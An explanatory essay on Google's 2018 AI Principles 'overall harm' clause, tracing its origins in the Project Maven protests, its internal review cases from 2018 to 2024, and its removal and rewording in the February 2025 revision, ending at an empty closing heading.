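# Google's 2018 "overall harm" clause and its rewriting in 2025

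## What the 2018 clause said and where it came from

In June 2018, Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its own work on artificial intelligence. They consisted of seven objectives for its AI and a list of four kinds of application that it would not pursue. The first item on that list, the overall harm clause, ruled out technologies likely to do more harm than good. It also let Google go ahead with risky projects if the company believed the benefits were much larger than the risks. Google replaced the whole text in February 2025.

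### Project Maven and the drafting of the principles

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that began in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Its first algorithms went to Somalia by the end of that year, and more than half of their detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. Google joined in September 2017. Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, answered calls to cancel the contract in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018), where she described the work as "low-res object identification" with the overarching intent of saving lives. Executives spoke of a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

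The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in Maven in March 2018. According to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest by early April. The count later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. The letter called on Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and publish a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). Such a policy would have been a categorical ban, a rule that excludes a kind of application whatever its benefits.

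Greene told a staff meeting in April that Google was drafting ethical principles, and that she was sorry the company had signed the Maven contract without them, according to Meyer (2018), in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*. On 1 June she told her division that the contract would lapse in March 2019 with no follow-on, a decision that Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) put down to the protests. The principles appeared six days later. (Staff have less leverage now: Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, found management unmoved by a letter against a new Pentagon deal.)

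The revolt only partly explains the principles, though. Frey (2020), in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, dated the start of the drafting to mid-2017, before Google had signed the Maven contract. According to Google's biography *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Gennai wrote the principles with a group of experts in 2017. Neither account dates the individual clauses. The ban on weapons responds directly to the petition, but the overall harm clause does not, since the petition had not asked for any weighing of benefits.

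### The text of June 2018

Google published the principles on 7 June 2018 in a blog post by Pichai, who called them "concrete standards" that would govern research, product development and business decisions. Under the seven objectives, AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that accord with the other principles. Then came the heading "AI applications we will not pursue" and four items:

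- technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, "overall harm", with the balancing test attached;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance tools that collect or draw on information in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
- anything "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

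Pichai also said that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google's *AI Principles*, the company's standing copy of the text, adds the line "this list may evolve" under the exclusions.

### The clause, part by part

The first of the clause's two sentences names what Google will not build: "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." The most important word is "overall," which limits the ban to technologies that do more harm than good. Almost any technology harms somebody, so a ban on all harm would have stopped most of Google's business. The ban covers probable harm as well as proven harm, but a technology with a small chance of causing a disaster might not count as "likely" to cause overall harm.

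The second sentence of the clause applies "where there is a material risk of harm", a lower threshold than likely harm. Google did not define "material" or "harm", and *Google*, an analysis by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, called the meaning of "harm" vague. A reviewer who judged a risk immaterial would never reach the weighing that follows.

Once a project has met the trigger, Google will go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". This is a balancing test, a rule that permits or forbids a project by comparing its benefits with its risks. The word "substantially" makes the test harder to pass, because benefits that only slightly exceed the risks are not enough. The text doesn't specify whose benefits count, so they could be the customer's, the public's or Google's own.

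The clause's second sentence lets Google proceed where "we believe" that the benefits are large enough, so an honest but mistaken belief would satisfy it. The first sentence has no such phrase and covers any technology that causes overall harm, whatever Google believes. Read strictly, the two sentences could conflict over a product that Google sincerely thought beneficial but that did more harm than good. In practice, Google decided both questions itself. *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), a first reaction from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that Google had not committed itself to independent and transparent review, so the public would have to rely on "internal, secret processes".

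The clause ends with a duty to "incorporate appropriate safety constraints". The word "and" joins this duty to the threshold, so even a project that easily meets the threshold must have safeguards. But safeguards also reduce the risks being weighed, so a project may meet the threshold only because of them.

### A balancing test at the head of a list of bans

The other three items on the list contain no such comparison. If a product is a weapon in the sense of the second item, its benefits do not matter. These three items are prohibitions, while the first sets the conditions under which Google may proceed, even though the heading they share suggests four prohibitions.

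The first of the seven objectives, on social benefit, already contained nearly the same test as this permission.

| | Overall harm clause | Social benefit objective |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Projects with "a material risk of harm" | AI development and uses generally |
| Benefits | "the benefits" | "overall likely benefits" |
| Threshold | "substantially outweigh" | "substantially exceed" |
| Risks | "the risks" | "foreseeable risks and downsides" |
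| Judge | "we believe" | "we believe" |
| Form | Google proceeds "only where" the balance is good enough | Google proceeds "where" the balance is good enough |
| Further duty | Safety constraints | Account of "social and economic factors" |

The differences are small. "Only where" makes the clause's condition necessary, while "where" in the objective, taken literally, doesn't rule out going ahead when the condition isn't met. The clause also adds the safety constraints. The objective is wider because it has no trigger and counts "downsides" as well as risks. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) shortened the objective, dropped "we believe" from it and named "people and society" as the beneficiaries. It left the clause unchanged, so the clause still didn't specify whose "benefits" counted.

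Neither passage explains how to estimate the two sides. The nearest thing to guidance stands in the seventh objective, which lists four factors for evaluating the likely uses of a technology. Google did not tie them expressly to the overall harm clause, but each one bears on the weighing:

- Primary purpose and use covers what the technology is for and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use. It bears on how probable the harm is.
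- Nature and uniqueness concerns whether others already offer the same thing. If they do, Google prevents little harm by holding back, though it also adds little benefit by going ahead.
- Scale, meaning whether the use will have "significant impact", enlarges both sides of the comparison.
- The nature of Google's involvement runs from general-purpose tools, through integration for a customer, to custom solutions. It bears on how much of the outcome one can lay at Google's door.

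The factors have no assigned weights, and in the case of Project Maven they could support different conclusions. Greene said the project's purpose was to save lives. Writing for Amnesty International in *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles*, Abdul Rahim (2018) pointed to credible allegations of unlawful killings in the US drone programme that the software served. The uniqueness factor gave Google some reason to stay, since Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take its place, as Kraus notes. Maven was also growing, to more than 60 sites during 2018. Abdul Rahim found it impossible to say precisely what Google's involvement was because of the secrecy around the programme.

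People also disagreed about Maven's benefits. Kraus recounts that one member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul, arguing that better image analysis would have prevented the mistake. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people always promise the technology will save lives but never specify how. Greene did not place Maven under any of the four exclusions. She wrote that Google would honour the contract to its end in a way "consistent with our AI principles". Abdul Rahim thought this untenable, because if Maven broke the principles, Google had to cancel at once, and if it did not, the principles had "fundamental loopholes". Under a balancing test, it is quite easy to conclude that Maven did not break them. Video analysis is arguably not a weapon by "principal purpose",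 and if the weapons ban does not apply, the decision depends largely on what Google believes about benefits and risks.

### An invented example

The following invented example uses numbers to show the clause's arithmetic, though real reviewers would rarely have a single scale for everything that matters.

Suppose a tool has benefits of 100 and risks of 60, and reviewers read "substantially outweigh" as "are at least twice as large as". The benefits exceed the risks by 40, so the tool causes no net harm, and the first sentence of the clause does not exclude it. But it fails the threshold, which requires benefits of at least 120. If engineers add safeguards that cut the risks to 40 without changing the benefits, the tool needs benefits of only 80 and passes.

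Let *B* stand for the benefits, *R* for the risks and *k* for the multiple that "substantially" represents, with *k* greater than 1. The first sentence excludes projects where *B* < *R*, and the second excludes projects where *B* < *kR*. A technology that is likely to cause net harm always carries a material risk of harm, so the second sentence excludes every project that the first does. It also excludes projects whose benefits fall between *R* and *kR*, as the tool's did before its engineers added the safeguards. The famous opening words therefore add little to the threshold in the second sentence.

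So the outcome of the comparison depends heavily on *k*, and Google appears never to have published a value for it. Six months after publishing the principles, Google said they were "intentionally high-level" to leave room for changes in technology and circumstances. Frey, who worked on the reviews in Google's cloud division, warned other companies against any ethics checklist and described alignment with the principles as "often unquantifiable". Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) was more specific about risk, which it defined as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. It also had reviewers consider the harm of *not* launching a product, but it gave no ratio of benefits to risks.

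That is understandable, since false precision would have helped nobody, but it left the reviewers a lot of discretion. If "substantially" means one and a half times, the invented tool needs benefits of 90 and passes without safeguards. It also passes at the stricter multiple if someone raises the estimate of its benefits from 100 to 125, so a more optimistic forecast can help a tool pass just as a safety feature can.

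### The human rights objection

Some critics objected to weighing benefits against risks at all. *Google’s new principles on AI need to be better*, a June 2018 commentary in The Conversation, called this approach "not compatible with human rights". On this view, neither a state nor a company may develop an AI system that benefits some people at the expense of the rights of a few, or of one community. They must find a way to get the benefits without violating those rights.

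The commentary criticized the social benefit objective, but its argument applies equally to the overall harm clause, which makes the same comparison. In the invented example, risks of 40 remain after the safeguards. Most people would probably accept the result if those risks were spread thinly across millions of users. But the total would still be 40, and the tool would still pass, if the risks all fell on one small minority whose members lost access to jobs because of a biased algorithm. ARTICLE 19 raised this problem about the clause itself, saying that Google gave no details of how it would strike the balance when harm to one group benefits another.

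The critics could also appeal to an existing standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 11*, a company may promote human rights in other ways, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights" in its operations. A balancing test with no exception for rights permits that kind of offset.

Google's text partly answered the objection. The fourth item on the list ruled out technologies designed to violate human rights, whatever their benefits. But it covered only technologies whose *purpose* contravened the accepted principles, while the weapons ban two lines above covered "purpose or implementation". The UN principles, as The Conversation pointed out, cover the effects of what a company does as well as its purposes. A recruitment tool meant to match applicants to jobs has a lawful purpose, so the fourth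 item would not prohibit it even if it shut out an ethnic minority. The second objective said Google would "seek to avoid unjust impacts", but this was an aim, not a prohibition. Otherwise, the violation would be weighed with the tool's other harms and benefits, so the objection holds for unintended violations.

The argument is weaker against weighing in general. Human rights standards involve some weighing too: Google's 2022 update lists legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality as tenets that any acceptable surveillance must meet, and proportionality is a comparison of means and ends. But surveillance must also meet the other three conditions, however large its benefit. The overall harm clause had no such conditions.

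The fourth item needed interpretation even when applied to a technology's purpose. Abdul Rahim asked who decides what is "widely accepted", and EFF noted that international law had not settled how to apply many key human rights principles to AI. The text named no outside body to decide, so in doubtful cases the categorical ban, too, depended on Google's own reading.

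## How Google's reviewers applied the clause, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, Google interpreted its principles mainly through AI Principles reviews, which were internal assessments of products, research papers and customer deals. Reviewers applied the overall harm clause as one of their standards. Google published summaries of some of their decisions, and journalists uncovered a few more.

### From request to decision

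Any Google employee could ask for a review. The central reviewers also checked planned research papers and customer deals for risky projects that nobody had submitted, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). They then identified the principles relevant to each project.

Reviewers then assessed the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes for each product and deal, Google said six months after the principles appeared. The overall harm clause called for roughly this comparison. But reviewers judged each project against all the principles together, so it is often unclear which principle a decision was based on.

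Reviewers also looked for precedents, and Google's one-page summary *The AI Principles Review Process* likens this to case law. The central team kept a library of past cases, and from 2020 employees on an ethics fellowship added hypothetical cases about problems such as deepfakes. Courts often give a vague word a firmer meaning through a series of cases. Reviewers could have used the library to do the same for "substantially", but it was internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

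When reviewers found a problem, they proposed changes to the project, sometimes after consulting human rights experts from outside the company. Once managers signed off on the changes, they became part of the development plan. In 2022 Google adopted a risk framework that included "inherent risk", the risk before any safeguards. But Google approved most projects on condition that the team followed the reviewers' suggestions, so the final decision must have depended largely on the risk that remained after those changes.

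Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, ask for a more thorough rework or decide against it. Especially hard cases and those that affected several products went to a council of senior executives, which could change or stop a project. The council's decisions could become precedents.

### The three tiers and the Cloud committees

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes three tiers of governance. The first tier was the product teams, which had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The second consisted of the Responsible Innovation team, which Google founded in 2018 with about half a dozen full-time employees, and separate committees for areas such as health, hardware and Google Cloud. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives,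 so the hardest decisions fell to people whose own divisions might gain from a launch.

Google Cloud had two review committees, one for the AI products it built for general sale and one for early-stage deals for custom AI. The deal committee had four senior executives, and all four had to agree on every decision. That is a demanding reading of the clause's "we believe", since a single doubter could hold up a deal or send it to a higher level. A 2021 Reuters report carried by Claims Journal instead described the deal committee as a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. The larger number may include advisers, but neither account explains the difference.

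Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months and "hundreds" in the first year. It reported hundreds again in 2020 and 2022. In 2023 the number more than doubled to over 500, and most of those reviews were about putting generative AI into products, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Google appears not to have published how many projects its reviewers turned down, so the totals don't show how strict the reviewers were.

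### The text-to-speech paper

Google used the clause's own words in one published case, its review of a research group's paper on a more efficient way to produce synthetic speech. It described the review in its 2019 report. Speech systems often had to be retrained from scratch, sometimes on huge amounts of data, even for a slightly different task. The researchers trained their system once on a large amount of data and could then adapt it to new contexts with much less data and time.

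The reviewers saw a clear benefit for people who have trouble speaking, for instance because of ALS or a tracheotomy. They also saw that somebody could misuse the technique to deceive others by imitating a particular person's voice, or to get past a security system that recognises voices. They asked whether publishing the paper "might result in overall harm". They also asked about unfair bias, because the system might reproduce voices of some ages, accents or genders more easily than others.

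Google allowed publication because it judged the potential for misuse to be limited. The system needed higher-quality training data than arbitrary recordings from the internet, and listeners could still tell the synthetic voice from the real one. But Google decided not to release the models, or the code for making such models from arbitrary data, "due to the risk of overall harm". It planned to publish further research and put protected versions of the models on personal phones.

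Google's reasons for publishing all concern the risk. The report mentions the benefits for patients but never compares their size with that of the risk. Perhaps the reviewers found no "material risk of harm" in the paper and so never had to weigh the two.

Google's decision to withhold the code is harder to match to the clause's text. The clause excluded technologies *likely* to cause overall harm, but Google cited a *risk* of overall harm, which is a lower bar for refusal. Google may have meant that the code failed the test in the clause's second sentence, but its explanation is too short to settle this.

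The reviewers judged the paper separately from the code instead of accepting or rejecting the technology as a whole. This let Google share the scientific result without giving a working tool to people who could not have built one themselves. Withholding the code also looks like one of the "appropriate safety constraints" that the clause required.

Other text-to-speech projects later reached the senior executives, who decided that Google would not open-source such models at all. For these releases, Google had moved from weighing benefits against harms case by case to something close to a categorical ban. The policy also shaped Google Cloud's speech service and the Google Lens app. The reasons for publishing the original paper would no longer hold once a system could copy a voice convincingly from ordinary recordings.

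### Other cases and the grounds Google gave

Google's accounts of its other well-known cases do not use the words "overall harm".

| Case | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose facial recognition, 2018 | Google held it back | Open "technology and policy questions"; no principle named |
| Lip-reading research, 2018 | Google modified it | Possible misuse; no principle named |
| Celebrity Recognition API, by 2020 | Google released it to vetted customers | Surveillance, fairness and human rights |
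| Deepfake-detector paper, 2020 | Google published the paper and withheld the model | Possible misuse; no principle named |
| Creditworthiness, 2019–2020 | Google declined many deals, then paused custom work | Unfair bias, the second objective |
| Emotion recognition, 2020–2021 | Google held back new services | Cultural differences; no principle named |
| Large language models, 2021 | Google let research continue but required a full review before any launch | None published |
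| Imagen, 2022 | Google did not release it | Social biases and stereotypes |

The cases about misuse match the clause most closely. In 2018 Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not offering a general-purpose facial recognition API, an interface that would have let other companies build the technology into their own software. The ATRC agreed and advised Cloud to work on narrower products.

The Celebrity Recognition API was the first of these. Media companies wanted it to search their large film and video archives. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which warned that customers could repurpose the tool for surveillance. Google then defined "celebrity" narrowly, stopped customers from adding people to the list, and let celebrities opt out. The two decisions concerned much the same technology, but as in the invented example,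 safeguards changed the result, here by leaving far less room for abuse.

In the deepfake case, a researcher at Google and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had found five types of attack that could fool a leading detector of faked images. The researcher asked for a review before publishing. The reviewers worried that the paper would teach attackers how to avoid detection, but thought it would also help others build more robust detectors. As in the text-to-speech case, they approved the paper and kept the model private. This is arguably a second example of the clause in use, though Google did not name the clause.

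The lip-reading case was milder. Google had the researchers state more clearly how the work could benefit people with disabilities and which limitations of the model made misuse harder. Judging by Google's one-sentence description, the change may have affected only what the researchers wrote and not the system.

Reviewers also weighed benefits under the surveillance ban, although that item contained no balancing test. In 2022 Google credited a new surveillance framework with helping reviewers explain "how social benefit outweighs the potential for harm" in Dynamic World, a dataset that uses satellite images to map land use in near real time. This wording omits "substantially", which appeared in the overall harm clause. Land maps are an easy case, and the ban was hardly aimed at them. Still, the wording suggests that reviewers had made a habit of weighing benefits against harms even where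 the principles did not provide for it.

### Decisions about bias

The creditworthiness decisions are the best evidence that reviews could cost Google money. In 2019, Cloud's product committee looked at credit products and concluded that a system built with current data could disadvantage people by gender or race, a finding it confirmed in mid-2020. A financial firm then proposed a custom system for deciding whom to lend to, and the deal committee unanimously rejected it in October 2020, as Claims Journal reported. The deal committee had already turned down three similar proposals within a year. It then stopped all such deals until researchers made progress against bias, although Cloud expected the market to be worth billions of dollars a year.

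But these decisions are weak evidence about the overall harm clause, since Google cited its principle on unfair bias instead. The committee's reasoning also differed from a balancing test. Google hoped that AI would one day give more people access to credit, a real social benefit, but it did not report weighing that benefit against the discrimination. It postponed the work until it could reduce the risk. This is closer to what the human rights critics wanted in 2018, even though the unfair bias principle was written only as an aim.

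In 2020, the ATRC held back new emotion recognition services, partly because people in different cultures connect facial expressions with different feelings, Gennai told Reuters. Cloud's product committee blocked plans to detect 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment. It also put under review a 2015 tool that classified photographs of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

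When reviewing Imagen, a system that generates images from written descriptions, reviewers first considered the risk of deepfakes and violent or pornographic pictures. Google initially blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. This disappointed employees, especially because similar systems from other companies allowed such images. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could recognise the photorealistic ones well enough to block them. Google then allowed images of people without photorealistic faces. That dealt with much of the deepfake risk, but the model still tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, so Google did not release Imagen to the public in 2022.

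A year later Google reconsidered photorealistic images of people. It weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators, who could make high-quality material more easily. It decided to release the technology with strict testing and filters. Google did not cite the overall harm clause, but its reasoning covered risks, benefits and safeguards, as the clause's second sentence did. It did not say by how much the benefits exceeded the risks.

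### Language models and the launch of Bard

The ATRC ruled in 2021 that research on large language models could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review. By the end of 2022, LaMDA, Google's conversational model, had gone through eleven reviews. Its creators had wanted a public demonstration years earlier. Executives refused because the technology fell short of company standards on safety and fairness, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Digital Trends.

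OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put this caution under pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of potential harms. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal, described the effect on reviewers. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories, and in December 2022 Gennai told the Responsible Innovation team that child safety still required 100 percent, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness. These scores did not measure benefits against risks, so they are not direct evidence of how reviewers interpreted the word "substantially", but they do show that a standard became easier to meet when a competitor got ahead.

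In March 2023, two members of Gennai's team assessed Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, and recommended blocking its release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, and that she had added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

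Reviewers and executives disagreed about Bard, and the executives' view prevailed. If Gennai's account is right, Google followed the escalation procedure. It may also have complied with the overall harm clause, since "we believe" did not specify whose belief counted in such a disagreement.

### What the public record leaves out

Google chose most of these cases for its own reports, and it had good reason to prefer decisions that made it look careful. Even the Reuters article relied on interviews with the companies' ethics chiefs. Employees leaked the Bard dispute, however, and reviewers appear to have had the least influence in that case.

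No independent body checked how Google weighed benefits and risks. BSR examined the Celebrity Recognition API, but Google commissioned the work. In 2018 Google promised an external advisory group, but the three tiers it described in 2021 did not include one. Rights activists told Reuters that internal committees could not be truly independent and that competition limited what companies would disclose.

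Some projects were also not reviewed. The best known is Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider in December 2018 that Dragonfly was not among the first 100 or so projects reviewed, and Google did not immediately explain why. A review would have had to weigh the benefit of more information for Chinese users against the harm of censorship to their human rights. The omission matters more than any single review decision, because a balancing test has no effect on a project that nobody submits for review.

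Gaps in review seem to have persisted after Dragonfly. In April 2023, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary", apart from Google Cloud's. Reviews were required for research papers and for AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. In its report for 2023, Google said it had reviewed all generative AI projects. Both statements could be true if Google tightened the rules during the year, or if many products using older kinds of AI still didn't need a review.

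### The reorganisations of 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google said it had also enlarged the team and called the move a sign of maturity. In January 2023 it laid off at least three of its responsible AI staff, including the head of governance and programmes. That year Google increasingly merged AI reviews with its general system for managing business risks. Product teams now checked early designs against legal requirements as well as the AI Principles.

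Google rearranged its staff again in spring 2024. It moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and "other responsibility teams" to Trust & Safety, according to Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024). Google said it wanted clearer accountability and closer contact with the people building the models. It did not name the teams that went to Trust & Safety, so it is uncertain where the Responsible Innovation team ended up. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) later reported that about 90 responsibility staff were to leave DeepMind for the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy.

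## What the February 2025 revision removed, kept and moved

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its seven objectives and four exclusions from 2018 with three principles: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". It removed the entire section headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported the removal the same day. Asked for comment, a Google spokesperson sent a link to a blog post.

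James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote that post, *Responsible AI*. They announced that Google was "updating" its principles to focus on three tenets but did not mention the four exclusions, so readers had to compare the old and new texts to see what Google had removed.

### The two texts compared

The new text still contains a balancing test. The first of four items under "Bold innovation" commits Google to AI whose "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

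| Overall harm clause, 2018 | Text of February 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "cause or are likely to cause overall harm" | No equivalent | No express ban on net harm |
| "a material risk of harm" | No equivalent | The test covers all models and applications |
| "we will proceed only where" | "Developing and deploying models and applications where" | "Only" is missing |
| "we believe" | No equivalent | Google's belief is no longer part of the test |
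| "the benefits" | "the likely overall benefits" | Benefits must be probable |
| "substantially outweigh" | "substantially outweigh" | None |
| "the risks" | "the foreseeable risks" | Harms that nobody could foresee don't count |
| "appropriate safety constraints" | "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" | Safeguards move to the second principle |

In 2018 the clause's second sentence already excluded every project that the ban on net harm did, because the word "only" made its threshold a requirement. Removing the ban would matter less if the 2025 sentence had kept that word. Read literally, the new sentence describes what Google builds without ruling anything else out.

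That reading is pedantic, and Google probably doesn't intend it. *Google AI Principles*, a page by the policy-monitoring service ConductAtlas, paraphrases the sentence with "only where", although Google's sentence has no "only". Google once made the same addition itself. *AI Responsibility*, a Chinese translation of the 2018 principles on Google's developer site for China, renders the "where" of the social benefit objective as "only when". Still, Google could easily have kept "only". In their blog post, Manyika and Hassabis promised to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks", which commits Google to an assessment but not expressly to rejecting a project that fails it.

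Some of the other changes make the test stricter on paper. The revision dropped the "material risk" trigger, so a reviewer can no longer skip the weighing by calling a risk immaterial, although the social benefit objective never had a trigger either. It also dropped "we believe", so an honest but mistaken belief no longer satisfies the wording. Google still decides whether the benefits are large enough, so dropping "we believe" may have little effect in practice.

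The safety constraints moved further. In 2018 they were a condition for going ahead with a risky project. They now fall under a separate principle and apply from design to deployment, whatever the level of risk. Google now describes them in more detail but no longer makes them part of deciding whether to proceed.

The new principles contain none of the four factors that Google listed in 2018 for evaluating likely uses. One of them, the nature of Google's involvement, survives in the blog post. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that Google would consider whether an engagement needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". They did not say which would get closer scrutiny, but presumably it is custom work, because Google contributes more to the result. The words "widely-available" also preserve part of the old uniqueness factor. Neither text includes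 the factors of scale and primary purpose. Primary purpose is the greater loss, since it required reviewers to consider how easily someone could adapt a product to a harmful use.

### Whether Google rewrote the clause or deleted it

In April 2025, Hassabis said in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. On this account, Google rewrote the overall harm clause in a more positive form and kept its substance. The verb "outweigh" supports this reading because it comes from that clause, whereas the social benefit objective used "exceed".

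Nearly everything else in the new sentence comes from the objective. "Overall likely benefits" became "likely overall benefits", and "foreseeable risks and downsides" became "foreseeable risks". Like the objective, the sentence has no trigger and no "only", and it comes first in a list of things Google wants to do. The word "overall" now describes benefits, whereas in the clause it described harm. The wording therefore favours the other reading, that Google deleted the clause and kept the objective with a different verb.

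The choice between these readings makes little difference to the weighing itself, since the 2018 text contained nearly the same test twice. Hassabis is right that Google always weighed benefits against risks. But Turner (2026) pointed out in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis's "nothing's changed" cannot be right about the list as a whole. Turner, a research scientist who resigned after Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon in 2026, argued that a promise to weigh things up is not a principle. He thought a principle has to bind people beforehand, so that they cannot argue their way around it when the benefits look tempting.

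By that definition, the overall harm clause was not much of a principle either, because its second sentence left each risky project to a later comparison of benefits and risks. Turner's complaint fits the other three exclusions much better. Turner credits the 2018 commitments with making Google drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year, which suggests that such rules could cost the company a lot of money.

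### What happened to the categorical bans

The revision most affected the three items below the clause. The 2018 version banned weapons regardless of their benefits.

Suppose an army wanted a guidance system for an armed drone and could show that the system would save ten lives for every one it took. The 2018 weapons ban would still have excluded the system. Under the 2025 text, reviewers can count the lives saved as benefits, and Google can accept the work if it considers the risks small enough in comparison.

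Less changed for military products that are not themselves weapons, arguably including Maven's video analysis, because the balancing test already applied to them. The 2018 principles had left room for some military work, so Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* overstated the deleted passage's scope when it described it as one that "prohibited military use".

Google kept one phrase from the exclusions, "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In 2018 it ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened those principles. The phrase now appears under responsible development, where Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with them. In the same sentence, Google also promises to align with "user goals" and "social responsibility". It does not rank the three, although user goals can conflict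 with human rights, for example when a police force wants to track dissidents.

The new reference is broader than the old ban in one respect, because it isn't limited to a technology's purpose and so can also cover unintended violations. The wording in the blog post is also firmer, since Google promises there that its work will "stay consistent with" these principles. But even strict obedience to international law would not bring back the weapons ban, because the law of war regulates how armies use weapons and does not forbid weapons in general. The new text has no counterpart to the separate ban on surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms".

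A 2018 commentary in The Conversation objected that a company may not trade the rights of a few for benefits to others. That objection now applies more widely. The fourth exclusion had kept deliberate rights violations out of the weighing of benefits against harms, but whether they are still excluded depends on how strictly Google interprets a general reference to law.

Some flat prohibitions survive in Google's product policies and terms of use, which, as Manyika and Hassabis noted, still forbid illegal use of its services, for example. Unlike the 2018 list, these rules restrict Google's customers rather than Google itself, and a ban on illegal use doesn't rule out lawful weapons.

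### Google's reasons

Manyika and Hassabis argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. They also pointed to common standards in the AI frameworks published by the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. Google now based its annual responsibility report on a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Finally, they described a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

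The argument about general-purpose technology has some force. The same language model can summarise medical records or intelligence reports, so its principal purpose is hard to identify. But Google distinguished custom work from general-purpose tools in the same post, and it could have kept the bans for custom work. Common standards are a weaker reason, because a framework for managing risks helps a company build a product carefully but does not necessarily determine whether the company should build it at all.

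Geopolitical competition is the most direct explanation for dropping the weapons ban, but it doesn't explain the deletion of the overall harm clause, which never barred military work and already let Google count national security as a benefit. Google gave no separate reason for deleting the clause. Perhaps it did so only because the clause was on the same list, or because the clause seemed redundant.

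Hassabis defended the change to Axios in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said. He pointed instead to changes in the industry, where many companies, Chinese and Western, now offered capable models and much of the technology had become a commodity. He also thought Western democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited", for instance with defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks.

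These two arguments are in tension. If the technology is a commodity, it matters little whether Google sells it, but if Google has unique abilities, both its help and its refusal matter more. Hassabis may have been thinking of ordinary language models as the commodity and specialised defensive research as the area where Google has unique abilities. He added that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them. That is his personal view, and Google's principles contain no rule against such weapons.

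A better argument for weighing than any of these comes from Hassabis. In a passage from the book *The Infinity Machine* that Turner quotes, he recalled trying to negotiate safeguards for DeepMind with Google and concluding that anyone who sets bright-line rules years ahead will probably "draw the lines in the wrong places". As in the drone example, a categorical ban can exclude a project that would save lives. Turner replied that insiders with a say in decisions face the same pressure as any governance board, but with less transparency and with their shares and friendships tied to the company. Google's launch of Bard against its reviewers' recommendation gives this reply some support.

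### The critics and the senators' letter

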